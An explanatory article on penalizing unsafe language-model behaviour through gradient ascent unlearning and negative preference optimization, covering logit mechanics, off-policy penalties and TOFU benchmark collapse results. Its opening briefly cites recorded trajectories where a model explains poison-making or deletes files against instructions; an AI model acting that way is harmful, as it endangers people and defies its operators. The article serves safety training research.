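# What the collapse of gradient ascent unlearning teaches about penalizing unsafe behaviour

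## How training pushes a model away from a response

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model so that it stops producing harmful responses or actions. Developers can usually draw on trajectories from test transcripts, user reports and the logs of automated agents. A trajectory is everything a model produces in one attempt at a task, from a single answer to a long series of actions. In some trajectories, the model explains how to make a poison or deletes files against instructions. The obvious way to use such a record is to train the model until it is unlikely to produce that response.

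The simplest way to push a model away from a response is gradient ascent. It raises the model's prediction loss on chosen examples, where ordinary training would lower it, so the model assigns those examples less and less probability. Researchers first tried it in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model without training a new one from scratch. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained this way that soon produced gibberish. Related failures later appeared in preference training and reinforcement learning. In each case, the difficulty is to train on examples of bad behaviour without making the model worse at everything else.

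A developer could discard the bad trajectories and train only on good ones. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) grant that this is stable but note two drawbacks: good trajectories can be scarce on hard tasks, and a model that only imitates stays close to whatever produced its data. Scoring the bad samples against one another can also backfire. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports an attempt to train on mostly bad samples, with each sample's score compared to the average. The update raised the probability of outputs that were bad but not the worst. A stricter standard of comparison helped, but it mathematically amounts to adding gradient ascent, so the plain penalty tends to return.

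### Logits, log-likelihood and the gradient

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others.

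The probability of a response y to a prompt x, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Training uses the logarithm of that product, the log-likelihood, because a sum over tokens is easier to compute with than a product of hundreds of small numbers. The usual prediction loss, cross-entropy, is the negative of the log-likelihood.

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the direction of change that raises it fastest. A step along the gradient makes the response more likely, and a step against it makes the response less likely. For the logits at a single position the gradient has a short form, which Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, use in their analysis: one minus the probability for the token in question, and minus the probability for every other token. A step of size β against token a therefore does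 two things:

- the logit of a falls by β × (1 − p(a));
- the logit of every other token v rises by β × p(v).

The second line matters more than it seems to. The step raises the other logits in proportion to how likely their tokens already were.

In unlearning research, the forget set holds the examples whose influence training should remove, and the retain set holds those on which the model should perform as well as before. For a safety developer, the forget set would be the file of harmful trajectories, and the retain set a sample of ordinary work. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before training, used to measure change. Many methods combine the two sets in one update. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), the update descends the loss on the retain set and ascends the loss on the forget set, with a separate step size for each.

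The penalties that people have proposed differ mainly in one factor. The basic push against a response is minus the gradient of its log-likelihood, and a loss multiplies this push by a penalty weight w:

push = − w × ∇ log π(y|x)

For gradient ascent w is always 1, whether the response is still common or has all but vanished.

### A loss with a floor and no ceiling

Cross-entropy loss has a lower bound of zero but no upper bound, so lowering it and raising it are very different operations. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero. The loss is 0.69 at probability 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01, and 9.2 at 0.0001, and each further tenfold fall in probability adds another 2.3. An optimizer can therefore keep raising the loss on a response even when the model would not produce it in a million attempts.

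Zhang and colleagues identify a limitation of gradient ascent: its loss has no lower limit, because it is the negative of a quantity with no upper limit. Le Roux and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, when a model is trained directly on stored trajectories with rewards of +1 or −1. The part of the objective that comes from trajectories with a reward of −1 grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches zero, which drives logits towards minus infinity. This is why researchers are interested in bounded losses, which an optimizer cannot lower without limit.

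The size of the push is lopsided in the same way. The push on the token's own logit is 1 − p(a). As a model learns a token and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the push shrinks from 0.99 to 0.01, so training slows by itself. Unlearning reverses this, and the push is strongest when the token's probability is already near zero. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear classifier that already gives a forgotten label a probability near zero. The gradient on that example stays constant in size, so the distance the parameters move can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

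The argument for gradient ascent relied on the intuition that it undoes earlier training. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, points out that many such methods just reverse the sign of the learning rate, and that the convergence guarantees for gradient descent do not carry over. Shankar and colleagues, reviewing work up to the middle of 2026, conclude that gradient ascent sends the model along a new path rather than back through its original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

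### One step on four tokens

A four-token vocabulary is enough to show where the probability goes. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and every step has size 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One step against D | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Five steps against D | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.000002 |
| One step against A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
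| One step towards D | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The step against D lowers its logit by 0.99 and raises those of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. Before rescaling, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become roughly 1.09, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.004, which add up to 1.60. Dividing by 1.60 gives the second row of the table. B and C fall, although the step didn't penalize them, because their logits rose by less than the logarithm of 1.60, which is 0.47. Under this step, any token with a starting probability below 0.47 becomes less likely. A gains 0.08, nearly all of it from B and C, because D started with only 0.01.

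Repetition makes this much worse. After five steps, D's probability has fallen to about two in a million, which may be what the developer wanted. But B's has also fallen, from 0.30 to less than 0.03, and the model now writes A almost every time.

The same step against A has a milder effect. A has plenty of probability to lose, so the total before rescaling is 0.92, and every other token gains. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 0.93 to 1.01 after this step against a likely token, whereas it fell to 0.79 after the single step against D, an unlikely one.

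In the general pattern Ren describes, the penalized token's probability always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises. Tokens that were already unlikely tend to become even less likely, and the effect is stronger the less likely the penalized token was to begin with. Ren's intuition is that one way to lower the penalized token's probability is to increase the denominator of the softmax, and raising the largest logit does that most efficiently. Ren calls the result the squeezing effect and uses it to explain odd behaviour in preference training.

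Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that, for this exact update and any finite vocabulary, a step of any size lowers the penalized token's probability and never spreads the remaining probability more evenly among the other tokens. Even in the mild case, the step against A raised token B's share of the probability outside A from 75% to 79%.

Whether losing B and C does harm depends on what they stood for. Yeo and colleagues have some evidence from mathematics. They took wrong answers by Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, cut them off at different places and had the model continue 64 times from each cut. Where the model had been unsure of its next tokens, 16% of the continuations reached the right answer, compared with 7% where it had been confident. The sample was only 20 problems per model, but a larger model showed a wider gap. The less likely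 tokens at an uncertain point often let the model recover from a mistake, and a poorly targeted penalty removes them.

The last row of the table shows the opposite step, training towards D, which takes probability from A alone and flattens the distribution. This confirms that the two steps do not have equal and opposite effects. A step up followed by a step down also fails to restore the original distribution, and the probabilities end near 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 and 0.01.

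Unlike in this example, real training changes the logits only by changing shared parameters, so a push at one position also changes predictions elsewhere. Ren finds that the size of this effect on other text depends on how similar that text is to the penalized text, how severe the squeeze was, and how confident the model already was in the other response. A trajectory also contains many tokens, most of them harmless on their own, and a penalty on the whole trajectory pushes against all of them.

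### Why it matters who produced the samples

On-policy training uses samples from the current model, while off-policy training uses samples from an older or different model. REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, assumes on-policy samples. It draws a response, scores it, and updates the model along the gradient of the response's log-likelihood in proportion to the score, so a negative score penalizes the response. In practice, developers often train off-policy. The reasons Cao and colleagues list include reusing stored samples, generating text on some machines while others train, and the computation needed to draw new responses after every update.

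On-policy sampling automatically weakens the average push against a response as the response becomes less likely. In the four-token example, a thousand draws from the starting model contain about ten Ds, each of which is penalized. After a single step against D, another thousand draws contain about two. Each penalty pushes as hard as before, but there are fewer of them. Le Roux and colleagues make this argument in a footnote, where they note that a trajectory with a small probability is unlikely to appear in the data. Averaged over many draws, the push against a response is its gradient multiplied by its probability, so the penalty's weight falls to zero as the response disappears.

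With a fixed file, penalties don't become rarer as the response does. If the file holds a hundred copies of the response D, the model receives a hundred penalties on every pass, whether D's probability is 0.01 or two in a million. At the lower probability, on-policy sampling would produce D only about once in several hundred thousand draws. A file recorded from an older or different model can also contain many tokens to which the current model assigns low probability, and penalizing those does the damage, as in the step against D. The current model's own samples are mostly tokens to which it assigns high probability, as in the step against A. Even a file that matched the model at the start will stop matching it as the penalties take effect.

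Experiments with on-policy penalties support this, at least in mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 7,500 problems eight times each, and trained it only to make its wrong answers less likely. The penalties did not ruin the model. The share of test problems it solved on a single try rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, and the share it solved at least once in 256 tries stayed at 96.9%. Its entropy also stayed close to that of the original model. Training only on correct answers gave 74.1% and 91.2%, so in this experiment rewarding correct answers narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

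That last finding is consistent with the proof by Yeo and colleagues, as the step against A shows. The alternatives to A became slightly less even among themselves, but the distribution as a whole became more even because the penalty fell on A, the most likely option. Zhu and colleagues explain their result similarly. Their formula for the push includes the sampled token's probability as a factor, and the updates on a mistake stop once the model stops making it.

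The brake reduces only the average update, so when an unlikely response comes up, that one update is still full size. The brake also doesn't affect which response replaces the penalized one. Zhu and colleagues worked with models that were already strong at mathematics, so the next most likely answer was often a better one. After a harmful request, the next most likely response could be another harmful one in different words, which their experiment does not test.

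For stored data, the classical remedy is to weight each penalty by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the current model gives the response divided by the probability given by the model that produced it. The penalty then shrinks as the response becomes less likely. A response that had a probability of 0.01 when recorded and has 0.002 now receives a weight of 0.2. With this weighting, the average update on stored samples equals the on-policy update, provided the stored samples cover the responses that matter.

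Long responses make the calculation unreliable, because the ratio for a trajectory is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and small differences multiply. If the current model assigns each of 500 tokens a probability 1% lower than the old model did, the ratio is about 0.007, and if each probability is 1% higher, the ratio is about 145. Cao and colleagues note that the variance typically grows exponentially with length, and they judge the uncorrected ratio impractical for training language models. With penalties, the danger comes from large ratios. Le Roux and colleagues warn that a single excessive ratio can do substantial damage to the model.

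If a developer no longer has the model that produced the record, the reference model can replace it in the denominator. The ratio then no longer corrects exactly for the sampling, but it starts at 1 and falls as training makes the response less likely.

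## Gradient ascent on the TOFU benchmark and why it collapses

Jang and colleagues brought gradient ascent to language models in 2022 to make them forget private text they had memorized. A year later, Yao and colleagues added two terms to the loss. One trained the model towards an uninformative answer to the same question, and the other kept its predictions on the retain set close to those of the reference model. Many later methods also combined ascent with other losses, so Zhang and colleagues began by testing what the ascent term does alone.

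### What TOFU measures

Ideally, unlearning would produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set, but researchers rarely have such a model to compare with. In 2024, Maini and colleagues made this comparison possible with TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. They used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only by fine-tuning on those 4,000 pairs. Researchers can therefore fine-tune one copy of a model on all 200 authors and another, the retrained model, on all except those to be forgotten. The three standard tasks are to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

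Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forget set. For each question, the truth ratio compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' distributions of this ratio, and forget quality is the test's p-value. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no clear difference between the models. This threshold is easier to reach on the 1% task, where the test has only 40 questions from which to detect a difference.

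A model can fail this test by forgetting too much. The retrained model answers questions about the missing authors with fluent guesses and still gives the true answers some probability. A model that gives those answers almost no probability is as easy to distinguish from the retrained model as one that remembers everything.

Model utility measures how much of the model's other abilities remains after unlearning. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the invented authors it was not asked to forget, on real authors and on general facts about the world. A harmonic mean is very sensitive to its lowest value, so eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.001 give a utility of only 0.009.

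### Collapse within a few steps

Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released openly in 2023. They fine-tuned it on all 200 authors, then ran gradient ascent on the forget set for ten passes, with 32 examples per step. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

On the 5% task, utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. Meanwhile, the model's predictions on real-world questions unrelated to the invented authors moved further and further from the reference model's, and its answers turned into gibberish.

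Gradient ascent was useful only very briefly. On the 1% task, where Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model after every step, forget quality peaked at the sixth step, after the model had processed fewer than 200 examples. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality never reached 0.05, and after its peak it fell by many orders of magnitude.

People who use gradient ascent often stop training early to avoid this. Zhang and colleagues found that the best time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern. In practice, people can't use forget quality to find it either, because computing forget quality requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. On the two larger tasks, no stopping point gave meaningful forgetting.

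A developer who only wants to stop harmful answers has less reason to care about forget quality, because the model doesn't need to imitate a retrained one. Loss of utility matters just as much for this goal as it does for unlearning.

Another common remedy is to add a retain loss, which means ordinary training on the retain set alongside the ascent. Maini and colleagues found that this usually helps, but it did not prevent the collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. On the 1% task, the combination also peaked at the sixth step and then declined drastically. The gibberish answers that Zhang and colleagues print as examples came from a model trained with a retain loss.

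The same failure occurred in a tiny classifier with 128 trainable parameters, 200 points to forget and 1,000 to keep. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought its predictions on the forget set very close to those of a retrained classifier, with or without a retain loss. But as training continued, its predictions on the retain set moved away from the retrained classifier's and did not level off.

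A retain loss is unreliable partly because it has almost no gradient on text that the model already predicts well. It starts to counteract ascent only after ascent has damaged those predictions, and it directly protects only the text in the retain set. The gradient from ascent doesn't fade in this way. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two gradients can therefore balance at an arbitrarily low probability for the forgotten text, unless the retain gradient happens to be stronger.

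Yin and colleagues' own results with a retain loss were mixed. On the 10% task, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters kept a utility of 0.470, while one with 8 billion ended at 0.001, the lowest score among the 13 methods they tested on the larger model. These figures exaggerate the effect of size, because they scored the two models with different evaluation programs and none of the 13 methods reached 0.15 on the larger one.

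Yet the larger model had kept most of its knowledge. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 67.0% before unlearning. But its written answers about real authors and world facts barely overlapped with the correct ones. A TOFU utility near zero can therefore mean that a model has stopped writing usable answers, even though it can still pick the right one from a list.

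### Why the drift does not stop

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient ascent's constant push on examples the model has already forgotten. A classifier with two labels shows how quickly the push becomes nearly constant. Let s be the classifier's score for the true label, so that the label's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For an input of length 1 and a step size of 1, each step of gradient ascent lowers the score by 1 − p. The steps below start from p = 1/2.

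| Steps taken | Score | Probability of the true label | Size of the next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −3.7 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | −8.6 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 100 | −98.6 | about 10^(−43) | 1.00 |

The label is practically forgotten by the tenth step, but the score keeps falling by almost exactly 1 with every step after that.

Progress is much slower at the start. If the classifier gives the memorized label a probability of 0.99, the first push is only 0.01, and the probability takes about a hundred steps to fall to 0.5. Ten more steps bring it down to about 0.0002. A run can appear to do nothing for a long time and then overshoot within a few steps, which may partly explain why a good stopping point is hard to find.

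Zhang and colleagues prove that the drift is linear for logistic regression, the standard model for classification with two labels. They make these assumptions:

- The forget set has n examples, n is no larger than the number of input dimensions, and the inputs are linearly independent.
- The length of the initial parameter vector has an upper limit, and the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive limits.
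- The inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most a small constant divided by n.

Suppose gradient ascent then runs on the forget set alone with step size η. After any number of steps t,

C₁ηt/√n ≤ ‖X(θₜ − θ₀)‖ ≤ C₂ηt/√n

Here θ₀ and θₜ are the parameters before training and after t steps, X is the matrix of inputs in the forget set, and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that don't depend on t. The middle expression is the overall change in the model's scores on the forgotten examples. Because it lies between two multiples of t, it grows in proportion to the number of steps. The square root appears because the loss is an average over n examples, so each score changes by on the order of η/n per step, and combining n such changes gives η/√n.

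The proof is by induction. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, all other examples' pushes together can offset at most half of an example's own push, so the score of every true label keeps falling. As a score falls, 1 − p rises, so the push never becomes weaker than it was at the start. For negative preference optimization (NPO), the loss Zhang and colleagues propose instead, the same distance grows only with the logarithm of t.

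This theorem describes drift on the forget set and doesn't show that the model gets worse elsewhere. In logistic regression, each update is a weighted sum of the forgotten inputs, so the prediction for an input orthogonal to all of them would never change, however far the parameters moved. The drift can ruin a model only if the forgotten examples share features with the model's other inputs. TOFU's examples clearly do. Yin and colleagues calculate that about 44% of the pairs of neighbouring words in the 10% forget set also occur in the retain set. All text also shares the same parameters in a language model.

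### Growing weights in deeper networks

*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis from logistic regression, which has a single layer, to feedforward networks with any number of layers. It proves that if gradient ascent drives the cross-entropy loss to infinity, the logits also grow without limit. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying its weights by its inputs, so at least one of the two must grow without limit too. If the inputs stay bounded, the weights go to infinity. If they don't, the gradients of the last layer's weights become arbitrarily large at some steps, because each is the loss's gradient with respect to the logits multiplied by those inputs, and the gradient with respect to the logits doesn't shrink to zero. A further theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

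These proofs assume that the loss goes to infinity, a limit that no real training run reaches. They also leave out the retain loss and the attention layers of a language model. Experiments by Garg and colleagues partly fill these gaps. When they trained language models with a retain loss, the weights still grew excessively, much more in the feedforward layers than in the attention layers.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether growing weights cause the instability. They trained small additional weight matrices, called adapters, and passed them through a bounded function such as the sine, which stopped the added weights from growing past a fixed size. Training became substantially more stable, even though the loss on the forget set was still ordinary gradient ascent. This result supports the claim that growing weights cause the instability in practice better than the proofs do.

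In 2025, Pang and colleagues measured how extreme the outcome can be. As Shankar and colleagues report, gradient ascent on a Harry Potter benchmark drove the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to about 10^71. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that guessed uniformly among OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000, so ignorance alone cannot explain this result. The average loss was therefore about 163 per token, which requires the correct token's logit to be on average more than 150 below the highest one. The model must have been extremely confident in wrong tokens, as one would expect if the logits grew without limit.

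Yin and colleagues also ran plain gradient ascent on Llama-3.2-1B, using the 10% task. Utility was 0.000 and the model produced noise. In a run they tracked step by step, the loss on the retain set climbed into the hundreds within about ten steps. However, they included gradient ascent only to illustrate divergence, and the utility figure comes from a single run, which appears to have started from a model already trained with another unlearning method. The result shows a similar collapse in a newer model but does not closely replicate the original experiment.

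### When ascent stalls and when it works

Some researchers report the opposite problem, that gradient ascent barely forgets anything. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, look for the reason in the first stretch of training, while the model is still close to the minimum of the loss where its original training ended. Near a minimum, they can describe the loss by its curvature alone. Ignoring the randomness of mini-batches, each update then multiplies the model's distance from the minimum by a matrix:

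J = I − η(1 − α)H_R + ηαH_F

I is the identity matrix, which leaves the distance unchanged. H_R and H_F are the curvature matrices of the loss on the retain set and the forget set, η is the learning rate, and α is the share of the update given to ascent. The retain term pulls the model back to the minimum, and the forget term pushes it away.

Chang and Khanna say that unlearning "diverges" when the model permanently leaves the old minimum, and they count this as success. Zhang and colleagues use the word differently, for something that leads to the collapse. Chang and Khanna's analysis can't predict a collapse, because its approximation of the loss holds only near the minimum.

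Whether the model escapes depends on coherence, Chang and Khanna's term for how much different examples curve the loss in the same directions. If the forget set and the retain set are highly coherent, ascent and descent largely cancel, and the model stays where it is. Chang and Khanna prove that escape is certain once the combined curvature passes a threshold, which rises with coherence and falls with the learning rate. For gradient ascent without a retain loss, they argue that high coherence within the forget set can also slow the escape. Examples that a model has memorized through their individual quirks have low coherence, so they should be easier to forget.

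Chang and Khanna tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added random noise to the images, since more noise forces the network to memorize more. The forget set was a tenth of the training images, and ascent on it had a share of 0.3. With the least noise, the loss on the forget set was only 0.07 after 200 steps but reached 2.5 after 450, slightly above the 2.3 that random guessing among ten classes gives. With the most noise, it was 0.63 after 200 steps and 5.6 after 450. The results varied widely between runs, but the slow start and later acceleration match the two-label example, where a memorized label barely moves for about a hundred steps. A stall and a collapse may therefore be early and late stages of the same process.

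In some simple networks, gradient ascent provably works. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study the removal of one training example by a single ascent step of carefully chosen size. They build on earlier proofs that long training leads certain networks towards a solution in which the weights are a sum of one term per training example:

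θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇N(xᵢ)

In this formula, yᵢ is the label of example i (+1 or −1), ∇N(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output on that example, and λᵢ ≥ 0 is the example's coefficient in the sum. A step of gradient ascent on one example moves the network's weights in the direction opposite to that example's term. A step of the right length cancels the term and leaves the others unchanged.

Melamed and colleagues call the step successful if the new weights point in nearly the same direction as weights that approximately satisfy the conditions for a solution trained on the remaining data. They prove that the step succeeds for linear models and two-layer networks when the inputs have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal. A linear model has only one such solution, so the result closely matches the retrained model. A two-layer network can have several, and meeting the criterion is then necessary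 but not sufficient for a match. They also prove that, on a synthetic dataset, the step barely changes the model's accuracy on new examples.

This result is compatible with the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which also assumes nearly orthogonal inputs. The two differ in how long ascent continues. A second step would subtract the forgotten example's term again, more strongly than the first, and leave the model favouring the wrong label. Further steps would produce the linear drift. Zhang and colleagues expect that ascent may bring a model closer to the retrained one before it drives the parameters towards infinity, and the brief peak in forget quality on TOFU fits this.

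Melamed and colleagues can calculate the right step length from the trained weights. No comparable calculation exists for a language model, whose weights do not separate cleanly into one term per example. Its forget set may also contain hundreds of answers that the model has memorized to different degrees. The model then forgets some answers long before others, and gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the forgotten ones until the rest are gone too.

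## Negative preference optimization, a forgetting loss that fades

Gradient ascent would do less harm if it stopped penalizing each answer once the model had forgotten it. Negative preference optimization (NPO), the loss that Zhang and colleagues proposed, comes close to this by giving each answer in the forget set its own penalty weight, which shrinks as that answer becomes less likely. The weight comes from a method for training models on human preferences.

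### From preference pairs to a single penalty

That method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people preferred one response to the other. Let r₁ be the likelihood ratio of the preferred response, measured against the reference model, and let r₂ be the ratio of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is

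L = −(1/β) log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Lowering this loss widens the gap between the two log-ratios.

A forget set contains only responses to get rid of. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each one as a rejected response and drop the term for the preferred one. The result is the same as pairing each response with an imaginary preferred one whose probability never changes, since log r₁ would then stay at zero. They also double the constant in front. With r as the ratio of the one remaining response, the NPO loss is

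L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

The second form follows from the first because σ(−t) equals 1/(1 + e^t), and e^(β log r) equals r^β.

Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss is bounded below. It starts at (2/β) log 2, when r is 1, and approaches zero as r approaches zero. The 1 inside the logarithm creates this lower bound. Without it, the loss would be 2 log r, which is gradient ascent at double strength.

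The penalty weight comes from differentiating the loss. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of log r is simply the gradient of log π(y|x), and the chain rule gives

∇L = (2/β) × β r^β/(1 + r^β) × ∇ log π(y|x)

The two βs cancel, which leaves the weight

w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

At the start of training r is 1, so w is 1 and the push is the same as in gradient ascent. (Without the doubled constant, using DPO's original 1/β, w would start at one half.) As r falls towards zero, so does w. If a response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, w rises above 1 but stays below 2.

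The constant β determines how soon the penalty fades:

| Likelihood ratio r | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10^(−10) | 2 × 10^(−10) | 0.18 |

As β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 for any fixed r, so the weight approaches 1 too and the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss also becomes the gradient ascent loss, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

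A β of 0.1, a common choice, can still protect the model because r is the ratio for a whole response and shrinks quickly. If the probability of each of 50 tokens halves, r falls to about 10^(−15), and the weight falls to 0.06 at this β.

### How much slower the drift becomes

Zhang and colleagues prove a companion to their theorem about gradient ascent in logistic regression. The assumptions are the same, except that the step size η must also be at most 1. After t steps on a forget set of n examples, the overall change in the model's scores on those examples satisfies

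C₁√n log(C₂ηt/n + 1) ≤ ‖X(θₜ − θ₀)‖ ≤ C₁√n log(C₃ηt/n + 1)

The constants are positive and depend on β but not on t or n. The growth is now logarithmic in t rather than linear.

The logarithm comes from the weight, which is roughly proportional to e^(−βd) once the score of a forgotten label has fallen by d, so the steps shrink exponentially as d grows. A distance d that grows at the rate e^(−βd) follows the curve (1/β) log(βt + 1), up to constants. The proof bounds each score above and below by curves of this form.

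Zhang and colleagues call this drift exponentially slower than that of gradient ascent. To drift as far as gradient ascent does in t steps, NPO needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with t. The two-label classifier from the previous section makes the difference concrete. Starting again from a probability of one half, with a step size of 1, the score of the true label develops as follows:

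| Steps taken | Gradient ascent | NPO with β = 0.1 | NPO with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.6 | −7.4 | −3.3 |
| 100 | −98.6 | −29.5 | −5.9 |
| 1,000 | −998.6 | −53.5 | −8.3 |

With β at 1, NPO takes about 1,400 steps to reach the score that gradient ascent reaches in ten. With β at 0.1, the two methods hardly differ over the first ten steps, and a gap appears only later.

However, the drift never stops. A logarithm has no upper limit, so the score eventually passes any value. The loss's lower bound of zero doesn't prevent this, because the loss reaches zero only when r is exactly zero, which no finite score achieves.

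The theorem also covers a much simpler case than language model training. It assumes a single-layer classifier, forgotten examples that barely overlap, and plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and, as they note, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. If all the penalties fade together and the loss has no other term, AdamW may therefore restore some of the update size that the weight removed.

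### What NPO achieved on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on the TOFU tasks and Llama-2-7B-chat model on which gradient ascent had collapsed. On the 1% task, NPO came close to perfect forget quality, but some older methods also passed the threshold of 0.05. On the 5% task, only the NPO methods passed it. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that combined meaningful forgetting with well-preserved utility, and no method without NPO passed the threshold.

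These comparisons use each method's results from the pass where its forget quality was highest. The choice of pass matters less for NPO than for gradient ascent, because NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes and stayed there. Stopping NPO somewhat early or late would have changed little.

A model trained with NPO and a retain loss also gave better answers. When asked about a forgotten author, it wrote fluent sentences in the usual format but with the wrong facts, much as a retrained model would. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about the forget set tended to give that answer to common-sense questions as well. Zhang and colleagues remark that this may be tolerable for someone who only wants to prevent undesirable content.

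Zhang and colleagues then enlarged the forget set. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass the threshold when the model had to forget 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50%, with the two losses weighted equally, its forget quality was only about 0.001. When they multiplied the retain loss by 5, it passed 0.05 with a utility above 0.55. A factor of 12 gave the same result at 90%. For all these larger sets, they measured forget quality only on questions from the standard 10% set, so the figures don't cover most of what the model had to forget.

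Later results are more consistent on collapse than on forget quality. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran the 5% task with a retain loss alongside each penalty. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.79 and gradient ascent reached about 4 × 10^(−9), but their utilities were almost equal. Utility was 0.62 before unlearning, 0.57 after NPO and 0.56 after gradient ascent. The team includes three of NPO's four inventors.

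Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, had no such overlap and got a different result. On the 5% and 10% tasks, NPO's forget quality was below 0.001 for both models they tried. But its utility on Llama-2-7B was 0.53 and 0.51, compared with zero for gradient ascent. They trained for five passes instead of ten, used a different retain term, and chose their settings to erase as much as possible, not to imitate a retrained model. Any of these differences could explain the lower forget quality. NPO's ability to match a retrained model therefore seems to depend on tuning, but its utility advantage remained under the new settings.

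Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tracked the penalty weight during training, and saw its average fall quickly from 1 to 0 over a run of about 60 steps. Fan and colleagues found that most weights were still close to 1 during the first pass through the forget set. NPO therefore begins as gradient ascent, and it can damage the model before the weight has shrunk. In Fan and colleagues' runs, utility dropped more in the early passes with NPO than with the alternative loss they propose.

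### Why NPO still needs a retain loss

NPO drops the preferred response from DPO, so the training data no longer specify what the model should say instead, but the model still moves in a consistent direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, collected the answers that two small Llama 3.2 models gave after NPO training on the 5% task. Using gradients from checkpoints saved every ten steps, they estimated whether NPO's next update would make those final answers more likely, and found that it would at the checkpoints they tested. Nothing in the NPO loss makes those replacement answers good, but the retain loss helps with this.

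Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Utility rose steadily with the weight. To their surprise, forget quality also rose until the weight reached about 2, then fell. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the model's sentence patterns and answer templates while NPO removes the specific facts, so the two together bring the answers closer to the retrained model's. When the retain loss is weighted too heavily, NPO has too little influence to remove the facts.

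This improvement depends on how TOFU defines success. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, used NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget real people with popular Wikipedia pages. They had no retrained model to imitate, so their forgetting score rises as the model's answers move away from the truth. Adding a retain loss lowered this score from 89.7 to 82.6. A developer who wants to suppress harmful answers is in a similar position, and a retain loss would probably weaken the suppression somewhat.

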